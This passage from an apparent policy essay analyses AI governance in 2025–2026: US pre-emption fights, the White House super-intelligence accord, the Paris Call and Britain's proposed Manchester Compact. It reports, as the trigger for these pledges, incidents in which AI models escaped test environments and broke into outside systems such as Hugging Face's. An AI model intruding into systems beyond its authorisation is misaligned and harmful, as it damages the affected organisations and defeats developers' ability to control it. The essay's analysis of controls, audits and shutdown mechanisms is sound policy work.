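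The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States, and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the treaty still needs all three of the required ratifications by members. China did not help draft the treaty and cannot join until it is in force and the parties invite China.

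### Federal pre-emption in the United States

While states were writing these laws, politicians in Washington were trying to stop them. Under the American constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, a rule known as federal pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban. An attempt to put a similar ban in the annual defence bill failed that December.

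President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. The order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court that the law is invalid or persuade Congress to override it. SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order, and New York completed its own law in March 2026.

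Supporters of pre-emption have mostly argued that fifty different sets of rules would be a burden, and much less that companies' pledges make laws unnecessary. The clearest example of a company offering a voluntary commitment in place of state rules is OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom. OpenAI suggested that California treat a developer as complying with state law if it had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 lets the state accept an equivalent federal standard only for incident reports. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. The two companies had signed the same pledges but disagreed about a law based on them, so the pledges alone were a poor guide to their lobbying.

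New York's amendments have weakened the argument that developers would face fifty sets of rules, because the first two states to regulate frontier models now use nearly the same definitions. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a federal framework (Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*). Congress could adopt the same rules, and developers would lose little. Pre-emption would matter far more if a federal law required less than California's does, or required nothing and still overrode state laws.

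Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects state laws to keep differing but thinks a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe are possible. Democrats can hold hearings and call company executives without the president's consent, but to pass a law they need his signature or two-thirds of both houses.

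### From national law to agreement between states

European officials hope the election will help them abroad as well. In *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?*, Echikson and Bologa (2026) suggest that Europe could find partners in a Democratic Congress. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk, the EU has renewed its push for a global pact on AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, sees a chance to discuss global rules with Congress but expects slow progress. Her colleague Henna Virkkunen is raising the subject in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, arguing that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in often cross borders.

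The EU's ratification of the convention is the best evidence that domestic law makes a treaty easier to join. The EU declared that it would apply the convention's principles to private companies through the AI Act. It had already settled its internal disputes over that law, so joining the treaty added little difficulty. Companies that must obey similar rules in several places may also come to prefer a common standard, as the tanker owners did after the *Torrey Canyon*.

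A government that can regulate foreign companies through its own market needs a treaty less. The AI Office can fine an American developer that sells in Europe, just as a port could turn away an uninsured tanker whatever its flag. Strong domestic law can also cause disputes between states, and the American complaint about the European code suggests that one has begun.

The American laws are a weaker foundation for a treaty than Europe's because California and New York cannot join one, and their laws do not commit the federal government to anything abroad. If the United States ratified the convention, a clause for federal countries would let the federal government leave matters under state control to the states, as long as it informed them of the provisions and encouraged them to act. Ratification would need a president willing to ask for it and the votes of two-thirds of the senators present,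 so a Democratic majority alone would not be enough.

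## The pledges that followed the AI incidents of 2026

In mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that AI models had reached beyond their test environments. An OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation.

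Earlier AI pledges had followed a warning, whereas governments now had an event to respond to. The known damage was tiny compared with that of Chernobyl or Rana Plaza, but the disclosures changed what officials thought possible. In December 2024 the Dutch intelligence and counter-terrorism services had judged it very unlikely that AI acting on its own would affect national security. In September 2026 the Dutch senator Nicolaï asked the government, in *Vragen van het lid Nicolaï* (2026), whether it still believed this and whether Dutch law could deal with a threat from a private company's own system, with no hostile person or state directing it.

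### What leaders asked for in September

Some European governments wanted rules quickly. The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten wants EU AI talks at UN* (2026) reported on 17 September that the Netherlands planned talks with like-minded countries during the UN General Assembly the following week. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models appeared on the Finnish president's website on 21 September, and the Dutch government published it the next day. It is a political declaration, and no company signed it.

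The text in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluations.
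3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The third request went further than any of the AI summit texts. It would give an outside body some authority, which Abbott and Snidal call delegation, and it would tie that body's work to thresholds that governments had promised in Seoul to identify but never did. But the leaders asked states only to "explore" the idea, and they set no date.

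The request for mandatory testing is ambiguous. The leaders addressed it to companies, which can require their own staff to run tests, but only a legislature or a regulator can require a company to run them. The leaders did not ask anyone to pass a law, though they may have meant that governments should require the tests, which is how many readers would understand "mandatory".

The Finnish list named the president of the European Commission and leaders or ministers from 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Spain and Türkiye. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing. The leading developers are mostly American and Chinese, so most of the signatories were asking for restraints on companies in other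 countries and had little to lose if the request succeeded. Switzerland's supporters were in a similar position after Fukushima, when they proposed rules that would have cost them much less than they would have cost the United States.

The UN Security Council met to discuss AI on 23 September. The council can adopt resolutions that bind every UN member, so it is one of the few bodies that can create international obligations without a treaty. In their Paris declaration that November, governments and companies cited the council's meeting among earlier work on AI, but they cited no resolution from it.

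### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, and with Elon Musk, whose companies include xAI and SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump's administration now uses for AI in general. All three companies that had disclosed incidents signed. Microsoft and Amazon, which had accepted the White House commitments of 2023, did not sign.

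The accord is a voluntary code, barely a page long without the signatures. Mascellino describes its four layers:

1. **Internal controls** monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
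3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses the same controls.
4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from the teams and auditors and sees that the company acts on them.

Large companies check their financial accounts in a similar way. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed a law in 2002 that made executives responsible for internal controls, required outside auditors to examine those controls, and put independent board committees in charge of the auditors. The law also created a public board to inspect the audit firms. The accord has the same layers of checks, but no law requires them and no public board inspects the auditors.

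Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he also compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Signatories of any soft law accept a moral obligation. The government cannot fine a company for breaking the accord, but the company may lose reputation and perhaps the president's favour, which can matter a great deal if it needs federal contracts or export licences.

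The accord also seems to have required little that was new. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the six companies had already adopted several of the measures, and that existing safeguards had not always worked. The summer's incidents had happened at companies with similar controls. The outside audit is probably the most significant addition, since California's law does not require one.

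The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They also accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. This wording is weaker than that of the 2023 commitments, in which companies treated regulation as something to expect.

### From the September call to the Paris Call

French president Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. He had launched a similarly named call on cyberspace in the same week of 2018. About 50 people joined by video, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Governments, companies and research groups all signed the same text.

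The signatories said their text built partly on the September call. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) has the full wording, so readers can see what became of each request.

| September request | Paris Call, November | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing before release | Companies support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Became conditional |
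| Sufficient access for evaluators | Evaluation must be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements" | Vanished |
| Common standards | A common framework for evaluation and risk management, with technical standards and shared tools | Kept, in more detail |
| Shared reports of serious incidents | A general commitment to reporting and early warning, but only "exploring" whether a new mechanism would help | Partly conditional |
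| Expertise and trusted evaluation for every region | An existing network can help make methods and results more accessible | Weakened |
| An international institution | None | Vanished |
| Meetings of states when models cross capability thresholds | None | Vanished |

The promise on independent evaluation is so qualified that a company could admit no outside evaluators and still argue that it had kept its word. It would only have to judge that an evaluation was inappropriate or out of proportion to the risk. The wording on existing practices also spares companies from giving evaluators more access than they already do.

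Another clause could prove stronger. The signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under the oversight of those authorities and with independent evaluation. This adds nothing where a standard is already law. However, a government can recognise a standard without legislating, and companies that signed would then have promised to follow it. Governments could therefore make the Paris Call more demanding later without changing its text.

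Among the promises that the Paris Call adds to the September call is a commitment by developers to have mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This responds directly to the summer's incidents, which involved models still in testing. But developers do not promise to use these mechanisms. In Seoul, companies had promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not contain, a promise the Paris Call does not include.

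Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. All signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. An outsider could check this last promise fairly easily, although the repository has no deadline.

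The two texts are not strictly comparable, because the September signatories were making requests of others while the November signatories were making promises themselves. Requests can be more ambitious because they don't commit the signatories to act. Once companies had to agree to the wording, each could ask for an exemption, as reluctant governments do when they negotiate by consensus. This probably accounts for the new conditions on testing. It explains less well why the request for an international institution was dropped, since that request was addressed to governments, and five of the governments that had made it in September signed the Paris Call without it.

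### Who signed the Paris Call

Early press reports listed six governments, but the Dutch government's list has nine: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also names nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists a tenth company, Sakana AI of Japan, and four research and advocacy groups, including LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio leads.

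The two governments also published slightly different texts. The Dutch version and the one from the Élysée, the French president's office, include "verification" among the areas where the signatories see an urgent need for results. The Canadian version omits the word, which may be just a drafting slip. With a treaty, one government or organisation keeps the authoritative text and the official list of parties, so a reader would know which version to trust.

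The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*), although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Germany, Spain, Australia and the European Commission had signed the September call but are not on the Dutch list. Of the 20 countries on the Finnish list, only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both texts.

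Membership overlaps just as little among companies. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the White House accord and the Paris Call. Meta, the third company to have disclosed an incident, signed only the accord, as did Google. Nearly all the largest American developers have joined the accord, but no foreign government has. The Paris Call has nine governments as members, but they don't include either of the two countries that matter most.

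### Shenzhen and the United Nations

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's article *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account of the talks, called for AI to remain under human control. Voice of America reported that Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks includes that agreement.

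An unwritten agreement is weaker than soft law because other governments cannot join or quote it, and the two parties may remember it differently. It can still be useful, and Lipson's explanation of the oral promises that helped to end the Cuban missile crisis also applies to Shenzhen. But the promises of 1962 were easier to verify, because each side could watch the other remove its missiles, while nobody outside an army can easily see whether a person made a particular decision.

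Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Of these responses, only his set a deadline for an international framework. Governments met the Rio deadline on chemical imports, which they had set themselves. The Secretary-General can only ask, so governments would not be breaking a promise if they missed his deadline.

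### Dates for the American companies

The White House accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it. They agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the schedule:

| Date | What each company should do |
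|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

These dates make the accord more serious than it was in September. The Seoul deadline seems to have prompted at least some companies to act. Most of the new milestones are also easy to check if the companies announce what they have done.

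The schedule mostly sets dates for creating teams and procedures. Stan points out that it sets no date for the auditors to finish. The companies must also hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may start work before there are definite standards to audit against. The final item is less firm than the rest, since each company "will aim to have" its committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

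Each company chooses and pays its auditor, and the auditor reports to the company's board, so outsiders may never see the findings. A board that learns of a serious weakness has good reasons to fix it, including the risk of being sued, but competitors and legislatures cannot learn from a report that the board keeps private.

### The signs of a first step or displacement

The signs used for earlier pledges can also be applied to these texts, though only a few months after the signing.

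| What to look at | September call | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date for binding rules | None | None, although the companies have dates for their own controls | None |
| Outside monitoring | Requests evaluators with enough access | Auditors whom the companies hire | Evaluators "where appropriate" |
| Who signed | No companies, and neither the United States nor China | All three companies that disclosed incidents | Two of the three, but not the United States or China |
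| Future law | States should explore an institution | Laws may eventually make sense | Signatories see a need for a clear regulatory framework |
| What signatories did next | Five signed the weaker Paris Call | Agreed on dates for the first controls | Britain put an international agreement ahead of its own AI law |

The September call looks most like a first step, because its signatories asked for an institution that does not exist yet. It also has the least power behind it. Five governments later issued a text that omitted the institution, and the others have little leverage over American and Chinese developers except through their own markets.

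The accord is the pledge most likely to displace binding rules. Its members include most of the leading American developers, its requirements are modest, and the government that sponsored it has opposed new rules. In Malhotra and colleagues' experiments, broad but shallow programmes weakened support for strict rules even among officials. An official who reads that six well-known companies have hired auditors might well conclude that the problem is under control.

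However, the accord could displace a federal law only if one was likely, and in September none was, because the president would have had to sign it. That changed in November, when his opponents won control of both houses of Congress. From January, companies will be able to cite the accord in hearings as a reason not to legislate, and legislators will be able to point out that the companies have already accepted its four layers as reasonable. A bill requiring exactly those four layers would be a useful test of whether companies oppose legislation itself, since they would have trouble objecting to its content.

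The Paris Call is harder to classify because its conditions on testing favour the companies, while its clause on national standards could help a government that wants to be stricter. Its effect will depend mostly on whether governments recognise demanding standards.

### A start, or enough

People who signed the same accord disagreed about its purpose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and credited the president's leadership. Vice-President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

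Self-regulation has some advantages. The companies understand their models better than any official, and they can change their controls in days. They also have a commercial reason to avoid another break-in, because customers will not give an AI system access to their email and bank accounts if they think it might misbehave. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made this argument at the White House when he said "safety is how trust is earned".

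The summer's incidents are evidence against relying on commercial pressure alone to make AI companies act safely, because the companies were already under that pressure when the incidents happened. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Commercial pressure to be safe also competes with commercial pressure to be first, which Anthropic gave as its main reason for dropping its promise to pause.

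CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the Paris Call "lacks teeth", a phrase a Wired journalist had used about Macron's cyberspace call eight years earlier. The text supports this criticism, because it contains no common limits on risk, no deadlines and no penalty. Nichols (2026) wrote in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, or how well they could work without the United States and China.

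Bengio's organisation endorsed the Paris Call even though he has called for an international AI regulator, so he evidently did not see it as an obstacle to one. Campaigners often accept a weak text because they can quote it later, as the Christchurch Call's advisory network did against European governments in 2020. But their endorsement may make the text look more adequate than they think it is.

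### Britain's plan for a Manchester Compact

The next attempt at an agreement will come from Britain, which takes over the presidency of the G20 at a meeting in Miami in December. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly in September that he would put AI at the centre of that presidency and seek common global principles and standards, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). He gave more detail to a committee of MPs on 30 November. He wants governments to agree on what he calls a Manchester Compact, with four "guardrails" described in Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

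- people can control AI systems, tell when they are going wrong and step in;
- developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham said he was responding partly to a letter from the AI Security Institute, which Britain had set up around the time of the Bletchley summit. The institute's experts believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. As Downs would have expected, a government body created during one wave of attention was helping to start the next. Britain had also just suffered a cyberattack on its Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham suspected that AI tools had made the attack possible.

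The four guardrails are principles that most governments could accept without changing anything, but the third could become more demanding. In the transcript *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister suggested that the independent experts might work inside the companies, which would give them much better access than the Paris Call promises. Byrne, one of the MPs questioning him, asked whether the companies would cooperate, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report. Burnham replied that people in the industry had told him that somebody needed to intervene.

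The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the Miami meeting. The standards may matter more than the compact itself, because if the British government formally recognised them, the promises that Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI made in Paris would arguably cover them. Google and Meta would still have made no promise to comply, although Burnham has also spoken to Google DeepMind's chair, Demis Hassabis.

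The G20 cannot make binding law and its leaders normally issue declarations, so the compact will probably be soft law unless governments decide to negotiate something else. Politico, in an analysis summarised by the Greek news site Enikos, compares Burnham's plan with Gordon Brown's use of the G20 to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crash. Brown could rely on existing financial regulators to turn the G20's promises into national rules, but few countries have a regulator for frontier models, and the American administration does not want one. Politico also expects reservations from Washington, competing ambitions from Beijing and disagreement within the British government.

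Britain has decided to seek an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). There is a reasonable case for this order, since Britain is a small market for the leading developers and a law written after an agreement would be more likely to match other countries' rules. But a national parliament can usually act sooner than the G20 can agree, and Germany and France passed their supply chain laws without waiting for a treaty. If the talks on the compact drag on, Britain will have delayed a binding law to wait for a pledge.
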